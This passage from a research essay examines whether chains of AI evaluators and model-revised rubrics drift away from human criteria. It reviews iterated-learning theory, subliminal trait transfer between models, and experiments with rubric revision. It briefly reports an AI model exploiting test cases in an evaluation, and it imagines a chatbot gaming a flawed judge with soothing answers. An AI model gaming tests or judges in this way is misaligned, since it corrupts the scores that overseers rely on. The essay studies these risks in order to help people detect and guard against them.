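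The researchers suggest that the rise and fall occurs because training the weights can briefly reorganise the language before the bias takes over. This pattern need not conflict with the steady amplification that Ren and colleagues proved. A chain with only two rules moves straight towards its endpoint, but a chain with many possible languages can pass through regular ones on its way to simpler and less expressive ones.

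For the best-70% filter, a larger model, LLaMA-2 13B, scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it was consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning. The filter was meant to imitate the need to communicate, which had kept human languages expressive in laboratory experiments. A scorer from a different model family, Flan-T5-XL, gave nearly the same result, 0.47. Random filtering discarded just as much text but had no detectable effect, so the benefit came from the choice of passages.

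The language still changed with the filter, though. A score of 0.48 is above both the starting text and typical human writing. The filter protected what it measured but only slowed other changes. The share of verbs with regular forms rose from 62% to 71% with the filter, compared with 87% without it.

The scoring model also stayed outside the chain. It was the same at every generation and never learned from the chain's output. An evaluator chain in which each judge helps train the next has no such fixed scorer, so this experiment is better evidence for keeping an independent judge than for trusting a succession of judges.

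Without a filter, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of their original diversity after ten generations, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Rhetorical questions disappeared early, while simple sentences lasted. The models began to write "wringed" for "wrung" by the third generation but mostly kept "went" until the tenth. If standards behave similarly, a chain of judges would lose the advisers' rarest distinctions first, and checking typical answers would not reveal the loss.

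A low temperature made the outcome worse here, although it had helped in translation. At a temperature of 0.5, compositionality ended at 0.24, compared with 0.37 at a temperature of 1. A low temperature concentrates a model's output on its most probable words. This keeps each translation close to the previous one, but in a training chain it leaves more of the model's unusual outputs out of the text that trains the next model. A developer who lowers the temperature to make a judge's verdicts more consistent could therefore be training the next judge on a narrower set of examples.

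These results come from small models released in 2023, with five runs per condition. The researchers tested compositionality only in English, and they acknowledge that nobody knows when fine-tuning resembles Bayesian learning. The most important limitation for evaluators is that the models passed on prose. A long passage carries information about thousands of features of a language, while a marked pair of answers may carry a single bit about a standard. That could make a standard easier to lose, though it might also be much simpler to learn than a language.

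### Losing detail or approaching the same endpoint

As with chains of people, the evidence for a shared attractor is that chains starting from different texts become more alike. Measuring how far each text has moved from its original can't show this, because two texts can both lose every fact they started with and still have nothing in common.

| Chains | Did different starting points come together? | What the results support |
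|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues, rewriting | Yes, on four measured properties | Shared attractors that depend on the model and instruction |
| Ghafouri and Ferrara, sweetener texts | Yes, in assertiveness | A shared attractor |
| *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* | Yes, but with only two kinds of starting text | A shared endpoint, along with the loss of rare forms |
| Ghafouri and Ferrara, library article | Not tested, as there was one text | Loss of detail, especially hedges and attributions |
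| Mohamed and colleagues, translation | Not tested | Loss and distortion of facts |
| Acerbi and Stubbersfield, stories | Not tested | Selective loss in a consistent direction |
| Gurkan and colleagues, programs | Not tested across starting programs | Chains confined to a few structures |
| Kouwenhoven and colleagues, invented languages | Not tested | Loss of distinctions |

Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the nine or so details that survived from the library article as an attractor, but all those chains began with the same article. Chains that began with a five-detail article might have kept two. The sweetener texts are much better evidence of an attractor because they approached the same level from both above and below.

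Losing detail can itself make texts converge. If a model deletes "perhaps" from one text and "undeniably" from another, both become moderately assertive without the model adding anything. This could explain much of the convergence in the sweetener texts, but not the chains in which GPT-4o-mini made texts longer, or the eulogy.

The charity could detect random loss of detail by starting several separate chains from the advisers' marks and comparing them, because the chains would come to disagree. The comparison would not reveal a shared attractor, because the chains would agree more and more as they moved away from the advisers' marks.

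## The argument that chained evaluators will drift, premise by premise

Developers replace AI evaluators in several ways, only some of which amount to iterated learning, so an argument that holds for one may fail for another.

### Four ways to replace an evaluator

The charity trains each new judge on the verdicts of the last one, which is iterated learning.

Another developer might keep the standard in a written rubric and ask each new model to revise it. This would be a transmission chain, like those in which models rewrote texts. The process would be iterated learning only if each new model had to infer the criteria from graded examples instead of reading them.

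Evaluators can also help people judge the next evaluator, as in the recursive reward modeling that Leike and colleagues proposed. People stay involved at every step, but the help they get can influence their decisions.

A developer can also swap in a newer version of the model and keep the same rubric. The scores can change, but there is no chain, because the new judge learns nothing from the old one unless the model's maker trained it partly on the old model's verdicts.

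### Drift, random error and exploitation

Unlike drift toward a prior, random error has no consistent direction. A developer can measure it by having one judge score the same answers twice. But a judge can give similar scores both times and still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an experiment in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

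Optimisation against a flawed score can look like drift even if the judge never changes. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) report that METR, which tests AI models, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploiting the test cases in a preliminary evaluation. Suppose the charity keeps Judge 1 for three years and trains its chatbot on Judge 1's scores. The chatbot could learn to write soothing answers because Judge 1 overrates them. The advisers would see the scores rise while the answers got worse, as they might if a series of judges had drifted.

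Both problems can occur at once, but the charity could tell them apart by keeping an old set of answers and having every judge mark it. If the verdicts on those answers change by more than repeat marking would explain, the standard has changed. If the verdicts stay the same, but the chatbot's newest answers please the judge and not the advisers, the chatbot has probably exploited the judge.

### The argument

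The case for drift toward a prior has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Each evaluator gets its standard only from its predecessor.
2. What the predecessor passes on is limited or noisy.
3. The evaluators have similar priors.
4. Those priors differ from the human criteria.
5. So the standard eventually comes to reflect the evaluators' priors instead of the human criteria.

Griffiths and Kalish's proof supports this inference for learners who sample a rule from their posterior, if the theorem's other conditions hold. A chain of learners who each choose the most probable rule can also lose the original standard, though the rule it ends with may not match the prior.

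Ulurmak and Kurban warn of a similar problem they call "meta-evaluation drift": when models evaluate models, the results can become consistent with one another while moving away from human judgment. Their survey covers 373 studies, but the passage on drift cites no experiment with a chain of evaluators. It cites other surveys, studies of how reliable judges are, and a theoretical paper about the limits of adding an AI judge when data are scarce.

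Ulurmak and Kurban's example also differs from iterated learning. One model evaluates another, a third evaluates that evaluation, and so on, and preferences such as fluency over accuracy can grow. These models check one another's work without learning a standard from it, so the theorem does not cover them. The warning that such chains will drift is a reasonable hypothesis. Ulurmak and Kurban also advise that agreement among AI judges is not enough to validate them, which would be sound advice even if chains never drifted.

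### Does each evaluator learn only from its predecessor?

Evaluators often learn from more than the previous generation's output. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that developers who replace human preference labels with a model's own still give the model human-written principles. If every generation gets the same principles, they act as an anchor. *When extremists win*, by Danielle Navarro and colleagues, describes earlier theoretical work on learners who also receive information from the world around them. Chains of these learners end near the rules that this information supports, rather than at the prior alone.

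A predecessor can also pass on more than its standard. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data that seem unrelated to it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise the experiment in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. A teacher model that preferred a particular animal generated training data, and the student came to prefer the same animal even though the researchers had filtered out every explicit reference to it.

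Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that began from different random weights. Their explanation was that when a student starts with the same weights as its teacher, imitating the teacher's outputs on any subject moves the student's weights in roughly the direction the teacher's had moved.

Tang and colleagues showed that a shared starting point helps a great deal but is not necessary. They compared students trained on number sequences from a biased teacher with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. In the table, "order" means the order in which the models saw their pretraining data.

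| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Students with a stronger preference than any control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Most of these models had only 160 million parameters, but *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that a preference for cats transferred strongly through number sequences in a model with 7 billion.

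*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that a biased judge can also pass traits to a student through preference labels alone, although each label holds only one bit. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had small models write lists of invented words or numbers. A judge with a favourite animal scored the lists, and the student trained on those scores without seeing anything the judge wrote. In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preference shifted toward the judge's favourite animal, relative to a student whose judge favoured a different one.

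The shifts were small. A transfer score of 0.035, for example, means that the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differed by about 7% between the two students. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, the transfer disappeared. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. But a judge's preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers could affect the student's own answers in the same way.

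Subliminal learning weakens the argument for drift in one respect. The Bayesian account assumes that a new judge fills every gap in the evidence from its own prior. If the judge also absorbs its predecessor's hidden traits, it will be a closer copy than training on the visible marks alone would make it. But it will also copy accidental faults, which nobody could find by reading the marked pairs. The transfer is strongest when each generation starts as a fresh copy of the same base model, which is also when the judges are most likely to share a prior.

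The effect may also depend on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that it was typically absent when they adjusted all of a model's weights but could be strong when they used low-rank adaptation, which needs fewer computing resources and restricts how the weights can change. Tang and colleagues did find it after adjusting all the weights of a small Pythia model, so adjusting them all does not reliably prevent transfer.

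### Does enough get lost at each step?

If each judge sees plenty of data, a chain may approach its prior too slowly for the developer to worry about. When each of the essay judges described earlier sees one mark of an essay, the chain moves 20% of the remaining distance to its prior in every generation. If each judge saw 100 independent marks of the same essay, the chain would move about 0.25% of that distance per generation, and five replacements would close roughly 1% of the gap.

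The usual reply is that few verdicts bear on the distinction at risk, as with the charity's 5,000 pairs. Another is that more data removes random noise but not a teacher's consistent mistakes. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026), a paper on models that learn from other models' predictions, argues that a student can inherit a persistent error even with abundant data. More marks from Judge 1 would make Judge 2 a closer copy of Judge 1, including its bias toward soothing answers.

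This kind of error need not grow along the chain, though. If Judge 1 goes wrong because its model cannot represent the advisers' rule, it will replace that rule with one the model can represent. A second judge built on the same model could then copy the replacement almost perfectly, so most of the loss would occur at the first step. Error is more likely to build up if every judge uses a different model with different limits.

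When one model is trained on another's outputs, corrections seem to be lost more easily than mistakes. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight methods for making a model ignore misleading cues, then trained student models on the corrected teachers' outputs. Ordinary training of this kind did not consistently preserve the corrections, and many students relied on the misleading cues more than their teachers did. The corrections survived best when teacher and student were of similar size.

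These experiments show a loss with a clear direction after a single handover, although they did not involve chains of judges. If the charity trained Judge 1 not to reward a soothing tone, it could not assume that Judge 2 would inherit the correction. A larger data set might not help either, since Feng and colleagues found that more data strengthened the transfer of hidden biases.

### Do the evaluators share a prior?

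The best evidence on successive judges comes from cases where a newer version simply replaces an older one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models use the same rubric to score the same machine-learning research proposals, in which human reviewers had already identified defects.

Two runs of the same judge can give different scores, so Zhang and Yang also had each version score the pool again. The last column of the table shows how much the set of proposals in the top 30% changed, beyond the change from repeat scoring alone. The table gives average scores and the separation of sound from flawed proposals in standard deviations.

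| Version change | Change in average score | Separation of sound from flawed proposals | Extra change in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly zero | 1.00 to 3.92 | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 14 points |

Most of the changes don't show up in the averages. The new Gemma was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, and these changes largely cancelled out in its average. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote comments specific to each one. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of its scores.

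Zhang and Yang also tested two pairs of commercial models on a smaller set. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations, and DeepSeek's "pro" model was more lenient than its "flash" model by 0.42.

The results show that even neighbouring versions of one model can apply the same rubric differently, with no common direction, which is a problem for the premise of similar priors if a developer keeps changing models. They cannot show whether a chain drifts, because these judges did not learn from their predecessors. Judges could still share biases that this experiment did not measure, such as a preference for a soothing tone. But *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched human ratings more closely than a single large judge did. The panel would not have this advantage if every family made the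 same mistakes.

A chain of learners with different priors can still drift, because the learners with the strongest priors can dominate it. In *When extremists win*, Navarro and colleagues simulated learners who passed on sentences that might or might not follow a grammatical rule. Half of them weakly expected 67% of sentences to follow the rule, and the other half strongly expected 9%. The chain settled at 27%, below the average expectation of 38%, because the learners with weak expectations adjusted to what they saw and the others hardly did.

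A small minority of biased learners can be enough to cause drift. In another simulation, 95% of the learners had no preference about the rule, and 5% began as if they had already seen about a hundred sentences that followed it. Almost 80% of the sentences ended up following the rule, and nearly all did when the learners were maximisers. Giving each learner more data made the biased minority more dominant, whereas in a chain with one shared prior, more data only slows the drift.

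Stubborn learners may also be right. Navarro and colleagues asked Australians and Americans who would win the next Australian election, after a friend who had been drinking recommended an answer. Most Americans followed the advice, while most Australians chose Malcolm Turnbull whatever the friend said. The researchers used these responses to simulate mixed chains, and Turnbull became the most common answer once 10% to 20% of the members were Australian. By the same logic, a few judges that consistently apply the human criteria could keep a mixed chain close to them, though a few that consistently favor soothing answers could pull it away.

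Even learners with identical priors can end up with views more extreme than those priors. Navarro and colleagues describe jurors who vote in turn, each after glimpsing the previous juror's vote. All of them have heard the same evidence, and each alone would favour the plaintiff with a probability of 60%. But each juror treats the glimpsed vote as new information that is 90% reliable. In the long run, they vote for the plaintiff 67% of the time, because they count the trial evidence twice, once directly and once through the previous vote. AI judges that learned from much the same text could make the same mistake. Judge 2 might take Judge 1's marks as independent support for a preference that both got from pretraining.

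The outcome also depends on how many teachers each learner has. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, simulated a large population choosing between two rules with priors of 0.6 and 0.4. When each learner took three examples from one teacher, 60% of the population ended up with the favoured rule, as the theorem predicts. When the three examples could come from different teachers, almost the whole population ended up with the same rule. Learners who had to explain a mixed sample with a single rule usually picked the one that had produced most of the examples, so the more common rule became even more common.

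The less favoured rule took over if slightly more than 55% of the population held it at the start. So a human standard that the models are mildly biased against could last indefinitely if enough of the first judges apply it and the developer trains each later judge on the pooled verdicts of many earlier ones. Smith cautions that learners who realised their data came from several teachers might behave differently.

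### Do those priors differ from the human criteria?

Language models learn from human writing and then from human feedback, so their priors should overlap a good deal with human criteria. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a finding that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. According to *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026), human annotators agree with one another about as often, but even the best judges deviate from people in systematic ways. Drift depends on these deviations, so overall agreement is weak evidence for or against it.

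A prior can also improve on the labels. *Residual-as-Teacher* notes that a student trained on a teacher's outputs can outperform one trained on the original data, because the teacher smooths out noise. Suppose a tired adviser marks 5% of the charity's pairs at random. Judge 1 would probably ignore those pairs because it looks for a rule that covers most of the marks, and Judge 2 would then learn from cleaner marks than the advisers supplied. The first step of the chain could therefore bring the verdicts closer to what the advisers want.

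However, a rare but deliberate distinction can look like noise. If blunt answers are correct in only 2% of cases, a judge may treat the advisers' preference for them in those cases as mistakes. The prior that corrects the advisers' careless marks could therefore also erase a deliberate one.

Replacing a judge can also move verdicts toward human criteria. In Zhang and Yang's experiment, the new versions of Qwen and Gemma separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better than the old versions did, measured against the defects human reviewers had identified. The premise that priors differ from human criteria is therefore probably true of some criteria and false of others. A developer would have to test each one, starting with those where the people's preferences are unusual.

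### When the human criteria move

In the argument, human criteria stay fixed while the chain of evaluators drifts away from them. But people's criteria are not always fixed, and working with an AI evaluator may change them.

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine practitioners use an assistant called EvalGen to set up automatic checks on the output of a model that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. GPT-4 suggested criteria and wrote candidate checks, the practitioners marked some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen kept the checks that best matched their marks. This is a small example of one evaluator helping people set up the next.

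The practitioners changed their criteria as they went along, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Some added a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake. Others reinterpreted a criterion to suit what the model was producing. Two first failed any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun, then decided to pass outputs if most of the entities were proper nouns.

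When people add a criterion after seeing a new mistake, they seem to be discovering what they already wanted, but relaxing one because the model keeps breaking it seems more like the model's habits shaping the human standard. The two are hard to separate, and no comparison group did the same task without the model's suggestions. But if people often relax criteria for this reason, keeping them involved at every step would not fully protect a chain from drift, because their standards would drift too.

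*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) reports a larger experiment, which found less drift than the title suggests. In it, 63 researchers each rated the same human-written research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, along with ideas generated by AI. Their ratings of the repeated idea rose by an average of 0.44 points out of 10, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. The importance they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change detectably.

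Individual ratings were much less steady. The two ratings had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score twice. This is better evidence of random error than of drift in what the researchers valued. It also limits how well any judge can appear to perform. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.59, a judge that matched each researcher's settled opinion exactly would correlate with single ratings at only about 0.77, the square root of 0.59.

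Zhang, Wang and Chen also fitted an AI evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. The AI-generated ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round. After they subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. A developer who measured only the raw gain might have credited the evaluator with an improvement that was really a change in how people used the scale. But the interval is too wide to rule out a modest real gain.

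Human verdicts can also be consistent but wrong. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* argues against treating them as a gold standard, partly because annotators tend to defer to apparent authority and overlook misinformation.

For a chain of evaluators, "drift from human criteria" can therefore mean distance from the criteria people held when the chain began or from the criteria they hold now. If the charity's advisers decide that tenants need gentler answers, a judge that preserves the original standard perfectly will no longer match theirs, while a judge that has drifted toward soothing answers will appear to have followed the change.

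The charity could measure both distances by asking the advisers to mark some of the original pairs again each year, along with new ones. Any consistent change in their marks on the old pairs would show how far the advisers' own judgments had shifted. Advisers who have not spent the year reading the judge's verdicts should do some of the marking, since those who have may have absorbed its preferences.

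## Rubrics revised again and again by models

Developers who write their standard as a rubric often ask a model to review it, and some repeat the review in a loop. Each review is then a generation in a transmission chain. Asgari and colleagues ran the closest experiment yet to a chain of written standards. They repeated the review for up to four rounds and measured how the rubrics changed, using outputs whose correct verdicts they knew.

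### Security reports with planted flaws

Asgari and colleagues invented 12 cloud computing systems and wrote an inventory of each one's settings. For each system, they prepared nine security reports written as if by an AI agent that had inspected it, and planted flaws in six of the nine.

In one system, a folder of payroll files is open to anyone on the internet and logging is off, so nobody can tell who has read them. A correct report mentions both problems. The flawed reports omit that logging is off, list a second open folder that doesn't exist, put the payroll files in the wrong account, or claim without support that an attacker could use the files to get into the finance system.

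For some reports, the researchers added another real weakness to the inventory, such as access keys that nobody had changed for 400 days. The judge saw this addition, but the people and models writing the rubrics did not. One report per system omits the extra weakness, to test whether a rubric can catch an omission that its writer did not anticipate.

One starting rubric was hand-written and had six yes/no questions per system. The other was label-taught. Claude Opus 5.5 drafted it alone, then revised it after seeing 36 reports marked pass or fail. Opus inferred from these labels that a report need not recommend fixes. It also added an open question about whether the report mentions every other real weakness in the inventory.

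Under the all-must-pass rule, where a single "no" fails a report, the hand-written rubric passed 97% of correct reports but caught none of the unanticipated omissions. The label-taught rubric passed 83% of correct reports and caught all of those omissions. The draft Opus wrote before seeing any labels passed only 5.6% of correct reports.

### The rubric mattered more than the judge

The low figure for the draft came mainly from its questions rather than from a harsh judge. In a test on 72 of the reports, 96% to 100% of correct reports passed the hand-written questions, whether the judge was Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, but only 0% to 4% passed a list of 12 questions written by Opus. Most of the questions that correct reports failed asked for something the task did not require, such as advice on closing the open folder.

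These judges followed their checklists closely, unlike the small judge that often ignored a reversed criterion. The choice of judge mattered much more when the rubric was vague. When reports needed top marks on a general scale for groundedness, completeness and actionability to pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56% and Opus 79%. This may help explain why Zhang and Yang, whose judges gave graded scores, found large differences between versions of the same model.

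Because a report must pass every question, each added question is another chance to wrongly fail a correct report. If each of ten questions wrongly fails 5% of correct reports, and the errors are independent, only about 60% of correct reports (0.95¹⁰) will pass. Allowing a single "no" raised the pass rate of Opus's draft from 5.6% to 69%.

A developer who looked only at accuracy could easily miss the problem. The draft caught 98.6% of flawed reports, so it would be right 89% of the time on a test set where 90% of the reports are flawed, but only 52% of the time on a balanced set.

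### Four rounds of revision

In each round, a fresh model session received the inventories and the current rubrics and was told to look for ambiguity, gaps, questions that another judge might misread, and flaws that no question would catch. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus each revised both starting rubrics, and Opus did so twice. In two further pairs of chains, Opus either had to keep the number of questions fixed or could only delete and merge questions. Sonnet graded all 108 reports after the second and fourth rounds.

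| Reviser | From hand-written: correct reports passed | From hand-written: unanticipated omissions caught | From label-taught: correct reports passed | From label-taught: unanticipated omissions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 97% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Opus, first run | 6% | 92% | 78% | 25% |
| Opus, second run | 11% | 92% | 81% | 8% |
| Sonnet | 64% | 33% | 67% | 25% |
| Haiku | 6% | 83% | 83% | 67% |
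| Opus, fixed number of questions | 72% | 25% | 81% | 17% |
| Opus, delete or merge only | 100% | 0% | 83% | 100% |

The hand-written rubric became much too strict after repeated revision. The share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% and 11.1% in Opus's two runs, and to 63.9% in Sonnet's run. Opus's rubrics caught most of the unanticipated omissions, but only because they failed almost every report.

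For the payroll system, Opus's final version of the rubric required a report to give advice on closing the folder, to mention missing logs on a second account, and to mention at least one minor weakness. All three correct reports failed each of these three questions. Across the 12 systems, the number of questions requiring advice rose from one to 13.

The label-taught rubric lost its open question instead. Opus deleted the question in nearly every system, and wrote in its notes on the payroll system that the question was vague and its example hinted at weaknesses that did not exist. That example described the kind of weakness the researchers had hidden from the revisers. Sonnet kept a completeness question but replaced "every other weakness" with a list of the items it expected. Haiku left the question open in some systems but in others added to it that the inventory contained no further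 weakness.

Opus's decision was reasonable, because none of the inventories it could see contained another weakness. The evidence for the question was in the labelled reports, which were not passed on with the rubric. Opus might have kept the question if a note beside it had identified the labelled report that prompted it, though Asgari and colleagues did not test this.

Only the chains restricted to deleting and merging stayed near their starting rates. Keeping the number of questions fixed did not help much, because Opus could still rewrite the questions.

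### What the revisers deleted

To find out which questions were useful, Asgari and colleagues divided the responsibility for each failed report equally among the questions the judge had answered "no". If the judge answered "no" to three questions, each got a third. This is a simple case of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among those who contributed to it. Here, a question's share is the fraction of all possible orderings of the questions in which it is the first to make the report fail.

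A question's share counts as credit if the report was flawed and as blame if it was correct. For question j,

credit(j) = Σ 1 / (number of questions that failed the report)

where the sum runs over the flawed reports that j failed. Blame is the same sum over correct reports. In the payroll system, one hand-written question asked whether the report avoided inventing exposures. It alone failed the two reports with invented folders, and it was one of four that failed the report naming the wrong account. Its credit was therefore 1 + 1 + ¼ = 2.25. Deleting it would have let two flawed reports through.

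Across all the chains, the revisers deleted 186 questions. Only two of these had wrongly failed a correct report, while 78 had caught a flawed report that no other question caught. That last proportion was higher among the deleted questions that Opus had learned from the labels, at 56 of 71.

The two figures are not equally informative. The starting rubrics wrongly failed few correct reports, so the revisers had few harmful questions to delete at first. The 186 also include questions merged into others in the delete-only chains, where the rubrics got much shorter without catching any less. The losses in the other chains still show that the revisers could not tell from a question's wording whether it was needed.

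### The same drift on human labels

The security reports and their labels were synthetic, so Asgari and colleagues repeated the test on two datasets labeled by people. In SummEdits, annotators had marked whether summaries of conversations were consistent with the originals. In RAGTruth, they had marked whether a model's answers and news summaries contained anything unsupported by their sources. Opus wrote a checklist for each dataset and produced a second version after learning from a set of human labels. It then revised both versions for two rounds. The researchers scored the checklists on other examples.

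| Starting rubric | Correct outputs passed, before and after | Flawed outputs caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SummEdits, Opus's own | 72.5% to 58.8% | 79.6% to 87.8% |
| SummEdits, label-taught | 78.4% to 58.8% | 81.6% to 85.7% |
| RAGTruth, Opus's own | 42.9% to 35.7% | 91.1% to 98.2% |
| RAGTruth, label-taught | 71.4% to 48.2% | 89.3% to 94.6% |

The revised version of the label-taught SummEdits rubric failed 10 more good summaries and caught two more bad ones. On RAGTruth, the revision failed 13 more good answers and caught three more bad ones.

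Hidden evidence explains these losses less easily than it explains the deletion of the open question. Opus had learned from the labels that annotators accepted light inference and small slips in minor details, and the rubrics stated these allowances. Opus removed or narrowed them anyway. In its note on the SummEdits revision, it wrote that it had "tightened leniency clauses a literal judge could exploit". It changed the RAGTruth rubric to require accuracy even in minor details, although the annotators had accepted such errors.

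More tests do not help if the model revising the rubric also writes them. Asgari and colleagues had a model write security reports that it thought should pass or fail, then revise Opus's draft rubric wherever the judge disagreed with it. The judge agreed with the model on 71 or 72 of the 72 test reports in every round, but after three rounds the rubric still passed only 5.6% of the researchers' correct reports. The model had put advice on fixes into the reports it meant to pass, so its tests contained the same mistake as the rubric. One revision using the 36 labelled reports raised the figure to more than 80%.

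### Approving edits one at a time

Asgari and colleagues then required each edit to pass a check before it was accepted, as with a proposed change to a computer program. Their most reliable check blocked changes to every question that came from a person or from human labels. It tested the remaining edits against labelled outputs and rejected new questions that failed a correct output, deletions that would remove the only question catching a bad output, and rewrites that had either effect.

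With this gate, nine of the ten security chains that needed a gate stayed within five points of their starting quality. Both the labels and the freezing were necessary. Labels alone could not protect the open question, because only one report per system showed the question's value, and the researchers set that report aside when scoring it. Freezing alone protected the question but let Haiku add requirements that some correct reports failed.

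The researchers also tried accepting or rejecting each revision as a whole, based on its results on four of the systems. This stopped nine of the ten chains from changing at all. In the tenth, Sonnet's second revision changed no verdict on those four systems and was accepted, but the share of correct reports that passed fell from 96% to 71% on the other eight systems.

The combined gate failed on Sonnet's chain from the label-taught rubric, where the share of correct reports that passed fell from 75% to 58%. Sonnet had reworded the open question so heavily that the program matching old and new questions treated it as an addition. On SummEdits, the gate recovered only half of the loss, and the rubric ended at 68.6%. The annotators' allowances there were often clauses inside longer questions, and some of those questions were not frozen because they were otherwise unchanged from Opus's draft.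 On RAGTruth, where all ten label-taught questions were frozen, the rubric returned to its starting level.

Freezing can also prevent improvements. In one RAGTruth chain with the label test but no freeze, the accepted rewrites raised the share of correct answers passed from 71% to 86% and also caught slightly more flawed answers.

### Studies in which revision helped

Other 2026 studies found that repeated revision improved rubrics without new human labels. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write rubrics and then revise them twice. They measured how closely each rubric's ranking of answers matched the ranking from an expert's rubric. The average correlation rose from 0.364 to 0.408 after one revision and 0.428 after two.

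Besides having a model read the rubric, the method grades sample answers from GPT-5.1 and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and removes any criterion that the weaker model passes clearly more often. On two of the four benchmarks, the model also saw expert-written answers or reasoning. Comparing the two models' answers can filter out bad criteria, but it could also favour whatever GPT-5.1 habitually does, since GPT-5.1 both supplies the strong answers and writes the rubric.

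Measuring rankings also hides the kind of drift that Asgari and colleagues found. If a revision adds a requirement that every answer fails, Rubricon's weighted scoring lowers all the scores by the same proportion and the ranking stays the same, but under the all-must-pass rule no answer passes. A revised rubric could therefore rank answers better while becoming useless for deciding which ones are good enough.

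In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran up to 15 rounds of revision, starting from an empty rubric. The rubrics' agreement with known preferences between answers rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. The method kept or rejected each new criterion by comparing answers that satisfied it with answers that did not. With up to ten rounds, its accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 71.1% for a rubric written in one go and 74.3% when a model compared only the wording of the rubrics.

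Revision based on wording alone therefore helped, unlike in the security task. But Yang and colleagues also began with no human standard that revision could damage, and they too scored pairs of answers without a pass mark. Another of their tests supports Asgari and colleagues. In it, two models had to choose between good rubrics and versions with a plausible but harmful criterion added. Judging from the wording, one model chose correctly in 38–72% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and the other in only 15–36%. Comparing answers written to each rubric raised these ranges to 73–91% for the first model and 65–77% for the second.

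In *EvoLM* (2026), Li, Xin and colleagues trained one model to answer questions and to write rubrics for grading its answers, while keeping a separate judge fixed. The training rewarded rubrics that scored newer answers above older ones, on the assumption that the model was improving. On health questions, the trained model's rubrics agreed with experts' rubrics on 58.4% of pairs of answers, up from 53.0% before training. The gain is real but small, as guessing would give about 50%.

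The criteria also became more specific. A general request for mathematical accuracy, for example, turned into a check for the answer 144. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) classifies this as intentional drift. Specific checks are easier for a small judge model to apply, but they can't detect an omission that nobody listed. This was the weakness of Sonnet's closed list.

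Several methods keep part of the evaluation outside the loop. *EvoRubric* (2026) adds new criteria to a set of base rubrics that never change. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) rewards criteria whose results correlate with correct final answers. In *SkillCoach*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026) revised rubrics for grading how AI agents follow written procedures. Their gate rejected any edit that deleted a critical step and tested the other edits on new attempts at the task. The rubrics' coverage of key points identified by people rose from 72% to 84%, so a gated chain can improve on its starting point.

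*EvoRubrics* (2026) makes the stronger claim that competition between a model and its rubric writer can produce a useful training signal without outside supervision. But a useful signal could still differ from the human criteria, as the security rubrics did when they caught almost every flawed report.

### How well this fits iterated learning

A shared bias seems to have shaped the direction of the edits. When they could revise the hand-written rubric freely, all three Claude models added questions that required advice, ending with 11 to 13 of these questions. The final rubric from Opus's first run had exactly the same pass and catch rates as the draft Opus had written alone. Any two rubrics that fail nearly everything will have similar rates, but these two also both required advice.

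The endpoints are harder to reconcile with a chain whose final state doesn't depend on where it started. Opus's two starting rubrics differed by 14 percentage points in the share of correct reports they passed, and the final versions differed by about 70. The straight-line method of Perez and colleagues would find no attractor here. More rounds might not have brought the rubrics together, because their pass rates barely changed between the second and fourth rounds.

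The wording of the rubrics may explain this. The hand-written rubric mostly did not mention advice on fixes, and Opus filled the gap with its own preference, much as a prior would. The label-taught rubric treated such advice as optional, and Opus never made it a requirement again. But Opus overruled explicit allowances on SummEdits and RAGTruth, so writing a preference into the rubric does not always preserve it.

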